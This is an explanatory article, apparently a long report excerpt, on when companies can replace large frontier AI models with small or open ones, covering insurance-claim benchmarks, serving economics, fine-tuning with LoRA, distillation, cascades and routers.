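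A company that needs only a small model could use a closed one, such as GPT-5-nano, and avoid running anything itself. The argument for open weights depends on what else the company needs. It can train an open model on its own records, keep the same version for as long as it likes, and run it on its own premises. Mo and colleagues did all of this with their warranty model, partly to keep claims data inside the company. In a letter that NVIDIA published in July 2025, a reader similarly said that many banks cannot send personal data to an outside model.

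### An insurance claim, step by step

Insurance claims include both kinds of work. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that has handled simple claims in Australia since July 2025. The claims are for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power, and they are usually for less than 500 Australian dollars. Seven AI agents divide up the work: they plan it, protect the data, check the policy, check the weather, look for fraud, calculate the payment and write a summary. A person then decides whether to pay. Processing time fell from about seven days to less than one, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Allianz does not give the size of the models it uses, but most of these steps are short and have a fixed form.

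Now suppose the same storm sends water through a customer's roof. An insurer might divide that claim as follows:

| Step | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the claim by type; copy out dates, policy number and amounts | Small model | The form is fixed, and software can check the policy number and the sums |
| Confirm that there was a storm | Ordinary software | A small model can fill in the place and date for the search |
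| Check one policy rule, such as the deadline for reporting damage | Small model, with spot checks | Each question is short, but a claim raises many of them |
| Decide whether the storm or a worn-out roof caused the leak | Person, perhaps with a large model's help | Evidence may conflict, and nobody can list every possibility in advance |
| Look for fraud | Small model for known patterns, person for the rest | New frauds may not resemble old ones |
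| Calculate the payment | Ordinary software | It is arithmetic once the facts are settled |
| Write to the customer | Small model for a receipt, large model and person for a refusal | A refusal has to answer this customer's particular case |

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims, partly tests this division. The smallest of the six models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, is a medium-sized open model with no special training in insurance. It judged single rules correctly 91.5% of the time, against 95.5% for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. On the cause of the loss, Qwen scored 71% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73%, and none of the six models did better than 76%, so a larger model does not solve that problem. But Qwen got both the decision and the amount right in only 47.5% of claims, against 69.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts got about 96% of amounts right on a sample.

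The scores on single rules also reveal a difficulty with splitting work into simple steps. Each claim involves about 23 rules on average. If mistakes were independent, Qwen would get every rule right in about 13% of claims and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 35%. The measured figures were 15% and 37%. A gap of four points on one step thus becomes a more than twofold gap over a whole claim, so each step can look good enough when the chain is not. (Many of the mistakes don't change the outcome. On the simple question of whether to pay, Qwen was right 74% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 80%.)

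Training on an insurer's own records might narrow the gap. Among usable answers, Mo and colleagues' trained model recommended the right repair 81.5% of the time, compared with 56 to 64% for the untrained small models.

### What the argument depends on

A small model suits only certain jobs, and stability probably matters most in choosing them. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted the harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, for small models working as agents on seven business tasks. The adapted harnesses worked best when every instance of a task followed much the same steps. Accuracy was 21.1% higher in the most uniform setting than in the most varied one. An insurer that rewrites its policies every few months would have to keep adapting the harness again.

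A company also needs enough tasks for the savings to cover the cost of adapting the harness. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent reviews departments' budget requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 22 cents per request, and a small model in an adapted harness costs 8% of that, so each request saves about 20 cents. If the adaptation took $20,000 of staff time, a hypothetical but modest sum, the company would break even after roughly 100,000 requests. At 500 requests a month, that would take more than 16 years.

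A person or program has to be able to notice mistakes, and plausible wrong answers are harder to catch than malformed ones. Kasnesis and colleagues asked models to operate devices that the building did not have. Of the 70 commands that the models issued anyway, 53 named a real device other than the one requested, so software that checked only the names would have let them through. In 62% of the insurance claims in *InsClaimBench*, Qwen made the right decision about whether to pay despite getting at least one rule wrong, so an insurer that audited only final decisions would miss those errors.

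Finally, switching to a small model takes engineering work. In the budget example, Google's open Gemma 4 26B scored 75% in an ordinary harness, far below Gemini's 97.3%. It reached 98.3% once the harness gave it a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and a block on sending the same message twice. Yang and colleagues had another AI agent find these changes, but that agent needed example tasks and a way to score the results. The NVIDIA group's procedure for replacing large models likewise starts with recording an agent's calls and cleaning the data. Lambert says hardly anyone is building the data and training tools to do this with the smallest models possible.

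## The argument for using one large general model anyway

A company that already pays for a frontier model can give it a new job by writing a prompt, without training or hosting anything. The same model can copy invoices and draft replies to complaints. People defend this with several arguments that are easy to mix up. Some are objections to small models, whether open or closed, and others are objections to open models of any size, including Kimi K3.

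### Strange inputs

Suppose a company has trained a small model on thousands of ordinary invoices, and a supplier sends a credit note, which looks like an invoice but records money that the supplier owes the company. The small model may copy out the supplier, date and total as if it were an invoice, and the company then pays a sum it should have received. A large general model has been trained on far more kinds of document, so it is more likely to treat the credit note differently from an invoice.

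This worry about small models is part of a broader objection, the one the NVIDIA group says people raise most often. The objection is that, of two models from the same generation, the larger will always do better on a language task, however narrow. It rests mainly on scaling laws, the regular improvement researchers observe as they make models bigger. The group also mentions a hypothesis that large models have a "semantic hub", where an idea has a similar internal form in any language or medium. If small models have no room for such a hub, they will be worse at applying what they learned in one setting to another.

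The group replies that scaling-law studies keep a model's design fixed, although small models do better with different designs from large ones. The studies also leave out fine-tuning, the further training of a model on examples of one task. A small model can also become more reliable by reasoning for longer. In response to the argument about the hub, the group says that agents break their work into steps so simple that deep understanding hardly matters.

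Fine-tuning is the best of these replies, since a large model's general advantage may matter little on a task when a small one has been trained on thousands of examples of it. But fine-tuning helps most with inputs that resemble those examples, so it does not solve the problem of the credit note. Longer reasoning uses up some of the saving, and small differences on simple steps can add up, as they did over whole claims in *InsClaimBench*.

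Some evidence suggests that smaller models' performance drops more on unfamiliar work. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested four models on a mix of public tests and tests whose questions are not public. GPT-5.4 mini is a cheap closed model, presumably much smaller than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI does not publish the size of either.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Opus 4.6 (closed) | GPT-5.4 mini (closed, cheap) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) |
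|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public, science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (non-public, rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |

GPT-5.4 mini was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public coding test and 37 points behind on PortBench, the non-public one. The unfamiliar tasks probably explain only part of the wider gap, because PortBench may also be harder and GPT-5.5 is the newer model.

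A company can limit the damage by sending unusual inputs to a large model or a person. The system still has to detect those inputs, and a small model that misclassifies a credit note as an invoice won't flag it for review.

### Closed models hold up better on unfamiliar tests

Lambert thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, which is an argument against open models of any size. CAISI's results support his view. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within five points of Opus 4.6 on both public tests in the table, but it was 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

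*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across more models. For a series of scores on each of 17 benchmarks, it counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that score. Open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten on the eight private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because open-model builders train towards them, or let some of the questions slip into their training data.

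Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts instead of the developers' own services, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on cloud chips and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. It still found an eight-month lag, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

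Mozilla reported two especially large gaps in September 2026. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual formula for Elo, a rating scale from chess, that lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. The other gap was in finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

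The knowledge-work gap may have narrowed since then. In Amazon's December results on a different test of professional work, K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best closed model. Lambert also noticed the weakness with long texts, and had to clear an open model's working context more often than Claude's or Codex's. Still, he considers open models far closer to closed ones than many people had expected, and doesn't think they are a fundamentally different class of model.

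Neither gap matters much to a company that extracts three fields from a one-page invoice. Even the average OpenRouter request is less than a hundredth as long as the text in the retrieval test. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, said that open and frontier models get "almost the same accuracy" on business tasks (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). This is weak evidence, because DevRev designed the benchmark he was describing. The retrieval result matters more to a buyer who needs to search long contracts.

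Closed models aren't necessarily robust either. GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on all three tests in the table that have results for both.

### Keeping the chips busy

A large model on a shared server can cost less per token than a small one with a single user, because the shared server spends less time idle. If most of a company's invoices arrive on weekday mornings, a chip that it rents to process them sits nearly unused for the rest of the week. OpenAI has customers in many time zones with many kinds of jobs, so when some customers need little computing, others can use the same chips.

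The NVIDIA group lists this argument among the objections to its own position. It accepts that a specialised model is harder to keep in steady use than a general one, and that cost estimates often leave out setting up the equipment and hiring people to maintain it. The group calls the objection "a valid view", says the answer depends heavily on the case, and considers the question unsettled.

The paper gives two reasons why small models might still be the better choice. New scheduling software, including NVIDIA's own Dynamo, makes a cluster of chips easier to share among many uses, and the cost of setting up such systems is falling. Both are true, but OpenAI can use better scheduling and cheaper equipment too, and neither helps much when a company has one chip and too few invoices to keep it busy.

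A more convincing reply is that the company can have a host such as Fireworks run the small model. These hosts also have plenty of traffic and combine requests from many customers. This works best for popular models in their published form. If a company has changed all of a model's weights, its requests can't be combined with other customers' requests. LoRA adapters largely avoid this problem because customers with different adapters can still share one base model.

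A bank that has to keep its data on its own premises can't send it to an outside host or a closed model's API. Whichever open model it picks, it has to run the model on its own chips and find enough work for them.

The central-serving argument is thus mainly against running one's own hardware, especially for large open models, which need more chips. It gives no reason to prefer a large model over a small one when the same provider can fill its chips with requests for either.

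The NVIDIA group concedes that large general models also have a head start. In 2024, companies invested $57 billion in cloud infrastructure for serving models, while the market for that service was worth $5.6 billion. The owners of those data centres want to keep them full, and developers have built their tools and habits around large models.

### One model to look after

A company with thirty specialised models has to maintain thirty sets of examples and tests. When it changes its refund policy, somebody has to work out which models were trained on the old policy. With a single general model, somebody only has to edit a few prompts. When the model's owner releases a better version, every job may improve at once, although a careful company will retest them all.

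According to the NVIDIA group, retraining a small model takes only a few hours of chip time, so a company can fix the model's behaviour overnight. That estimate leaves out the staff time needed to collect new examples and check the results, which would be the main worry for a company with thirty models.

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications about the practical difficulties of open models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production (in a live product or service), compared with 63% of those using closed models.

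Mozilla published the difficulties that 1,411 developers named:

| Difficulty with open models | Developers naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |

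Few developers complained about the models' performance. Those who had given up on open models mentioned cost about as often as those still using them, but mentioned operational problems more often.

Larger companies were more likely to run closed models in production, but not open ones. Among 954 professional developers, the share running closed models in production rose from 54% in businesses with up to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000. The share for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData infers that companies cannot overcome the difficulty of getting open models into production just by spending more, and Mozilla blames a lack of good tools.

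Mozilla has an interest in that explanation because it campaigns for open AI. When it announced the report, it urged readers to "be owners, not renters". The 12-point gap is more believable than the explanation because it is inconvenient for Mozilla's campaign. Another possible explanation is that open models are free to download, so they probably attract more experiments that nobody intended to finish. Among all the developers surveyed, about 40% had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one, a much smaller difference.

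The published results cover open models in general and do not separate small models from large ones, or models that developers host themselves from models they rent. A developer who pays a host by the token avoids much of the work of deployment and scaling, so the complaints may come mainly from people who run their own hardware. Decision makers also give a more positive account than developers do. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, which draws on a survey conducted with the Mozilla Foundation, found that 60% of decision makers reported lower implementation costs with open AI.

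Companies may soon be able to pay others to train specialist models for them as well. Lambert (2026) wrote in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that training efficient models for particular fields is becoming one of the main services in the open-model business. He has just founded a non-profit for this kind of training, so he knows the field but also has a stake in it.

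For a company that has only begun to use AI, one general model is probably the sensible choice, because the company may not yet know which of its tasks will still exist in a year. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that the software company SmartBear spent a year and a half finding out what AI could usefully do before it worried much about cost. It is now testing whether open models could do some of that work for less. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models become worth considering once a company has enough traffic, data from its users and a need to watch the cost of each request.

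### The closed laboratories' own cheap models

A company that finds its frontier model too expensive can switch to a cheaper model from the same laboratory, which is easier than switching to an open one. Often it has to change little more than the model's name in its software. It still has to test the cheaper model, but it needs no new hardware or training.

These models have become very cheap. In late July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, aiming at high-volume work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, arrived in September at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI credited improvements in how it runs its models and reuses earlier computation, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

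At list prices, a million average OpenRouter requests would cost about $16,000 on the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol, $800 on GPT-6 Luna and $360 on the open Qwen-3.5-9B. A company that moved from Sol to Luna would get about 97% of the saving it could make by moving to Qwen. The remaining $440 would pay for very little engineering. (The real difference depends on how many tokens each model uses, and could go either way.)

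Luna is a strong rival to small open models, but its appeal weakens the argument for using the largest model everywhere. A company that moves its invoices to Luna has accepted that processing them doesn't require a frontier model. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, made the same point to Gillin, saying that companies using frontier models for easy agent work are "chartering a jet to cross the street". A company that switches to Luna also takes on some of a small model's weaknesses, since a cheap closed model may handle a credit note no better than a small open one.

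Large open models can sometimes match cheap closed ones on price. In the spring, before OpenAI cut its prices, CAISI compared what DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini cost on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

Competition from open models may have contributed to the price cuts. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, OpenAI lowered Luna's price one day before DeepSeek released an improved version of its inexpensive open model V4 Flash, in a month when several companies cut prices or released more efficient models. OpenAI attributed its cut to greater efficiency, including better code written with the help of one of its own models. We can't tell from the timing alone whether competition also mattered.

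A buyer of Luna still depends on OpenAI to keep the price low and the model available. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of the software company Smartsheet, mostly uses Anthropic's and Amazon's models, but he thinks most software vendors are considering open models as protection against changing token prices. Open models can become more expensive too. In August, DeepSeek raised its output token prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla. But a customer who dislikes a host's new price can move the same weights to another host, or run them on its own chips, without retraining the model.

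## How a repeated task is moved from a large model to a small one

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from NVIDIA, describes how to replace an agent's large model one task at a time. A company records what the large model does, cleans the records, sorts them by task, picks a small model for each task, trains it, and repeats the process as its needs change. The company also has to test the small model before switching to it, and often keeps the large model for cases the small one can't handle.

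### Collecting examples

The company first logs its agent's calls to the large model, except those made in conversations with people. Each record holds the prompt, the response and the contents of any calls to other software. The group recommends encrypting the log, limiting who can read it and removing anything that identifies where a record came from.

As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model. A support desk that gets 2,000 messages a day collects 10,000 examples in five days, while a finance department that reviews 500 budget requests a month needs 20 months.

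A trained model may repeat text from its examples, so an account number in the log could appear in an answer to a different customer. Standard software can find and mask most such details. For internal documents, the group suggests automatic paraphrasing that disguises names and figures. Disguising figures this way would spoil examples for invoice processing, where the model has to copy them exactly. For those examples, it makes more sense to put the same invented supplier and amount in both the invoice and the answer.

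The next step is to sort the records into tasks. Clustering software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar numbers, and then groups the prompts whose numbers are close. Many companies can skip the clustering because their agent's code already uses a separate prompt template for each job. The best task to move first is usually the one that makes up the largest share of the bill, as device commands did for the home-automation agent.

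### Choosing and training a small model

The group suggests choosing a model by how well it follows instructions, how much text it can take in, its benchmark scores on similar tasks, its licence and its memory needs. A better prompt is worth trying before any training. *Tau² Benchmark* (Hejman, 2025) describes rewriting the instructions for GPT-5-mini, a small closed model, on a test that simulates customer service. The model's success rate rose by more than 20%.

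Better prompts helped less at Airbnb, which needed a model to check whether content on its site broke its rules on transparent pricing. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that the model had to answer within 200 milliseconds, thousands of times a minute. They expanded the prompt from about 400 words to 2,700, adding worked examples and common false alarms, but the models that were fast enough improved only modestly. Airbnb then fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a small open model from Google, on hundreds of thousands of its own examples.

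Fine-tuning shows the model a prompt $x$ with the wanted answer $y$, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. It does so by reducing the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. If the model gives the right one-token label a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. At 90% it is 0.11.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores several numbers for each one. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes of memory to train, but only 16 gigabytes to run.

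LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular blocks of weights. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

in place of $W$. The product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but it contains only $r(d+k)$ trained numbers. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, a size that occurs in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It has about 58.7 million weights. With $r = 16$, LoRA trains 294,912 numbers, or 0.5% as many.

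$B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The tradeoff is that $BA$ can change the matrix's output in only $r$ independent directions. This is often enough to teach a format or a set of labels, and a company can raise $r$ if it isn't. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at about 4 bits each during training, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter.

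### Learning from the large model's answers

The logged answers came from a large model, so a small model trained on them is learning to imitate it. This is distillation, with the large model as teacher and the small one as student. (Some closed models' terms restrict this use of their output.)

The student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities than from its final answers. Suppose the teacher gives a support message a 70% chance of being a refund request and a 25% chance of being a complaint. A student trained on those probabilities learns that the message is a borderline case, which it couldn't learn from the label "refund" alone. An open-weight teacher provides all its probabilities, but a closed model's API usually returns the text and at most a few probabilities.

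In another version, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this method at the investment firm Bridgewater to train a model that picks out documents relevant to investors, as described in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. They also had experts label examples, which matters because a student that only imitates its teacher has little chance of surpassing it. They report that their model beat frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Their partner, Thinking Machines, sells the training service they used.

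A company can also train a small model to do better than its teacher by discarding the teacher's bad answers. In *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues trained small models only on large-model outputs that had passed an automatic quality filter. They tested this on data extraction, tool use, a maze game and questions that required several searches, and found that the small models could outperform the large one and cost up to 30 times less to run. The researchers work on TensorZero, software for this kind of training, so they had a reason to choose tasks that suit it.

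### One base model for many tasks

LoRA is also what lets the single base model in Lambert's proposal serve many tasks in one batch. For each request $i$, the software computes

$$Wx_i + B_i(A_i x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the request's data at that point in the model and $B_i$ and $A_i$ belong to the adapter for its task. The first part uses the same weights for every request, so the chip reads $W$ once for the whole batch. Only the second part differs between an invoice and a support ticket, and it involves far fewer numbers.

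An adapter with 1% as many weights as an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 160 megabytes. A company with thirty tasks therefore needs around 21 gigabytes for one shared model and thirty adapters, compared with 480 gigabytes for thirty separate models. The shared model and its adapters fit on one H100 with plenty of space for requests, while the separate models need six H100s.

If one task has enough traffic to keep a chip fully busy, the company can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently. This removes the extra computation, but that copy of the model can then serve only that task.

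Sharing a base model also makes every task depend on it. An adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, so a company that moves to a newer base has to retrain and retest all thirty adapters. The base also has to be large enough for the hardest of the thirty tasks, even if a much smaller one would do for the rest.

### Testing and switching over

The NVIDIA group's steps don't include a separate test between training and periodic retraining. A careful company sets aside some examples before training starts and uses them only to compare the old and new models. The most recent examples are best, since they show how well the model handles inputs that have changed a little. The company also has to remove test examples that nearly duplicate training examples. If a supplier sends the same invoice every month with a new date, testing on February's copy will make a model trained on January's look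 better than it is.

People have to check at least some of the answers used to grade the small model. If the company treats the large model's answers as correct, the test only measures how often the two models agree, and it marks the small model wrong for correctly answering a question the large model got wrong.

The number of test cases also matters. A score of 95% on 200 cases has a margin of error of about three points either way, which could be as large as the difference between an acceptable model and a bad one. With 2,000 cases the margin is about one point, and Airbnb used 10,000 cases.

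Airbnb scored its models with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the model flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Fine-tuning raised Gemma4-E2B's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. The closed model GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of 0.88. The comparison favours Gemma4-E2B because Gibson and Elmalaha chose the cut-off at which it scored best on the test examples, but with 10,000 examples the effect should be small.

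Airbnb's model returns a probability that an item breaks the rules, and the company sets the cut-off above which items are blocked. A higher cut-off blocks fewer legitimate items but lets more bad ones through. GPT-6.1 Sol returned only a verdict, so making it stricter or more lenient would have meant rewriting the prompt.

After the test, a company can run both models on live requests while still using only the old model's answers. It can then move a small share of the traffic to the new model and keep the old one ready in case something breaks. Charlie Labs, a company that builds AI agents, checked quality before moving one narrow step to a small closed model. The cost per call fell by about 90%. Each call was also slightly faster, though the company could not show that the whole process was faster.

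### Cascades and routers

A small model may handle most requests well and fail on the rest. A cascade sends every request to the small model, checks the answer, and passes failures to a large one. If an attempt costs $c_{\text{small}}$ or $c_{\text{large}}$, and a share $p$ of requests is passed on, the expected cost per request is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{small}} + p\,(c_{\text{small}} + c_{\text{large}}) = c_{\text{small}} + p\,c_{\text{large}}$$

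Using the large model every time costs $c_{\text{large}}$, so the cascade is cheaper whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{small}}}{c_{\text{large}}}$$

In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, a thousand requests cost $0.35 on Qwen-3.5-9B and $6.62 on GPT-5.3-chat. A cascade that tries Qwen first would save money even if 94% of requests then had to go to GPT-5.3-chat as well. Qwen got about 35% wrong. If the company could detect exactly those and send only them to GPT-5.3-chat, the cascade would cost $2.67 per thousand requests, 60% less than GPT-5.3-chat alone. If the small model cost a third as much as the large one, the saving would fall to about 32%.

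The formula underestimates the cascade's cost in two ways. Every answer has to be checked, so $c_{\text{small}}$ should include the cost of checking. The requests passed on are also likely to be harder than average, so each will probably cost more to run on the large model.

A router chooses the model before either has tried the task. This avoids paying for failed attempts, but the router must choose based on the request alone. Agarwal and colleagues' router, for example, is a small text classifier that picks the cheapest model it predicts will call the right software correctly. The best-known early systems of both kinds are FrugalGPT (2023), a cascade, and RouteLLM (2024), a router trained on people's preferences between answers.

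A router can save money even if it chooses no better than chance, because sending random requests to a cheap model also cuts the bill. A fair test therefore compares it with a system that assigns the same mix of models at random. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* makes this comparison for two routers. The one that routes by a request's meaning did significantly better than chance, while the one that scores complexity by fixed rules did not. At savings of about 58%, the first answered 82 of 90 exact-answer questions correctly and the second 71. LiteLLM makes both routers, so it had no obvious reason to report that one of them failed.

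It is harder to switch models in the middle of an agent's job, so that an expensive model makes the plan and a cheap one carries it out. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, tested this on records of 20 jobs that had cost their firm, Workloft, $109 on Claude Opus 4.8. Switching to the cheap model once planning seemed finished, and returning to Opus if anything difficult came up, would have saved 2.5 to 3.6%. Staying with the cheap model would have saved 43 to 62%, but 38% of the steps after the handoff looked hard by at least one of their criteria, such as an error that forced a new plan. Because they only replayed old records, they don't know how many of those steps the cheap model would have got wrong.

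### A cascade for programming tasks

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, studied a cascade on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each model separately, then used the recorded runs to calculate how a cascade would have performed on the 466 problems with complete records from both models. Three of the four authors work for the chipmaker AMD.

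Every problem went first to GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters and is medium-sized by the OpenRouter bands. If it ran out of time or its code failed the problem's tests, GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion parameters, started the problem from scratch. This method was compared with an idealised router that was given the time each problem would take a human programmer and sent any that would take more than an hour straight to the large model.

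| Method | Problems solved | Chip-hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 71.2% | 2,585 | – |
| Cascade, two-hour limit | 73.4% | 2,160 | 16.4% |
| Idealised router | 73.4% | 2,122 | 17.9% |

On problems that would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, the cascade saved 33.5%. Flash solved 62% of these, 36% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones.

The overall saving is modest for a model a twelfth of the size because most of the bill was still for the large model. The reported times and costs imply that GLM-4.7 ran on eight chips. If Flash ran on one, its attempts used about 17% of the original chip-hours, and the problems it passed on to GLM-4.7 used another 67%. The average wait would have risen from 41.6 minutes to 84.5. The authors recommend the method for background work.

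The study concludes that running time is a good guide to difficulty and that a complicated router may not be worth building. Its evidence about running time is weak. The cascade saved the most with a two-hour limit, which was also the limit for any run in the study, so the tests mostly decided which tasks went to the larger model, and the time limit had little effect. A developer with a new bug rarely has a complete set of tests for the right fix and would have to rely on a worse check.

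The perfect check may also explain why the cascade solved more problems than the large model alone. It gave the cascade a second try at every problem Flash failed, while the large model alone had only one try at each problem. The authors suspect that some of the gain is random variation between runs.

The idealised router could also have been better. It had data on how hard each problem was for a person, but it still sent all the medium ones to Flash, which failed at most of them. A router that could predict Flash's failures would have avoided those attempts.

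### A banking test at 7% of the cost

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, O'Reilly, December 4, 2026) reports a much larger saving. On a benchmark of banking tasks, Nambiar changed the instructions instead of the weights. He adapted the prompt to each model because the same prompt can lead different models to make different mistakes. In one configuration, he also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success on held-out tasks and reported the full cost of running the models at three budget levels.

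At 7% of the cost, the system could escalate very few tasks. By the cascade formula, sending more than 7% of them to a model as expensive as the frontier one would exceed that budget before counting the cost of the small model. Most of the system's performance must therefore have come from the prompts, unless the larger model was fairly cheap.

The figure leaves out developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark comes with such a test, but a bank would have to build one. Nambiar's result is best read as what a company could save if it already has a good test and enough traffic for the savings to cover the development cost.

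### What goes wrong

The most dangerous errors are still plausible ones that nobody detects, and models differ in how they fail. *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026), by Fronset, a company that ranks models by cost and quality for particular tasks, compares two models on a classification job. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus mostly failed by answering too briefly, which software can spot, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 mostly chose the wrong category, which may go unnoticed.

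A poor check also makes a cascade look cheaper. If the check misses half of the small model's errors, about half as many requests go to the large model, and the bill falls. A company that tracks only its costs would mistake this for an improvement.

Simple rules catch some errors. For example, an invoice's lines should add up to its total, and its supplier should be in the company's records. The model's own probabilities also help, since a company can escalate any answer with a probability below, say, 90%. But a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, especially when the input is unlike its training examples. To find the errors that remain, people can check a random sample of the answers that passed. If 2% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about ten errors, enough to reveal the problem and often its cause.

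Inputs also change over time. When a company launches a product, for example, customers may write about faults that no training example mentions. The share of requests passed to the large model may then rise, which is a useful warning, or the small model may assign the new messages to an old category with high confidence. The NVIDIA group recommends periodically retraining the small models and the router on new data. Gibson and Elmalaha advise against fine-tuning for tasks that change from week to week, and would instead use a frontier model with a good prompt.

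Retraining is harder than the first training because, after the switch, the log mostly contains the small model's own answers, and training on those would reinforce its mistakes. The log still includes the large model's answers to requests the small model passed on, but these are the difficult cases and don't represent ordinary ones. The company needs to keep sending a random sample of all requests to the large model, or to people, for as long as it uses the small one.

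Distillation copies the large model's errors. Scattered mistakes do limited harm because the correct examples outnumber them, but a consistent mistake is worse. If the large model always treated credit notes as invoices, the small model will learn to do the same.

The NVIDIA group suggests keeping only examples from jobs that ended well. That removes some bad answers, but a job can end well despite a mistake, as many of the insurance claims did. Checking the student against its teacher won't catch the mistake about the credit note, because the two will agree. Someone who knows the accounts, or at least a different large model that may not share the mistake, has to check the answer.

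## Tests of small open models against large ones on narrow tasks

Researchers test small open models either with only a prompt or after fine-tuning. The two kinds of results should be kept separate, because a model that does badly with only a prompt may do well after fine-tuning on ten thousand examples. Most of the models that came close to frontier models in 2026 without fine-tuning were medium-sized, with 26 to 35 billion parameters.

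### Tool calls of increasing difficulty

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested how much of an agent's work open models can take over without extra training. They wrote 30 tasks in six levels of difficulty and gave them to 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and to OpenAI's GPT-5. They scored 16,542 runs in total.

Every model worked on the same invented database with the same eight tools, including one for searching records and one for submitting a decision. No task depended on a live website, so an outage could not cause a failure. To pass, a model had to reach the right answer through the required steps. Calling a tool that did not exist or repeating an identical call counted as a failure.

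The best open model overall was Google's Gemma 4 26B. On the runs that can be matched one to one, it and GPT-5 both passed about 60%:

| What the task requires | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Likely range of the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction without tools | 100% | 80% | +9 to +33 |
| Make one tool call | 100% | 98% | 0 to +7 |
| Make two calls, using the first result in the second | 73% | 82% | −24 to +7 |
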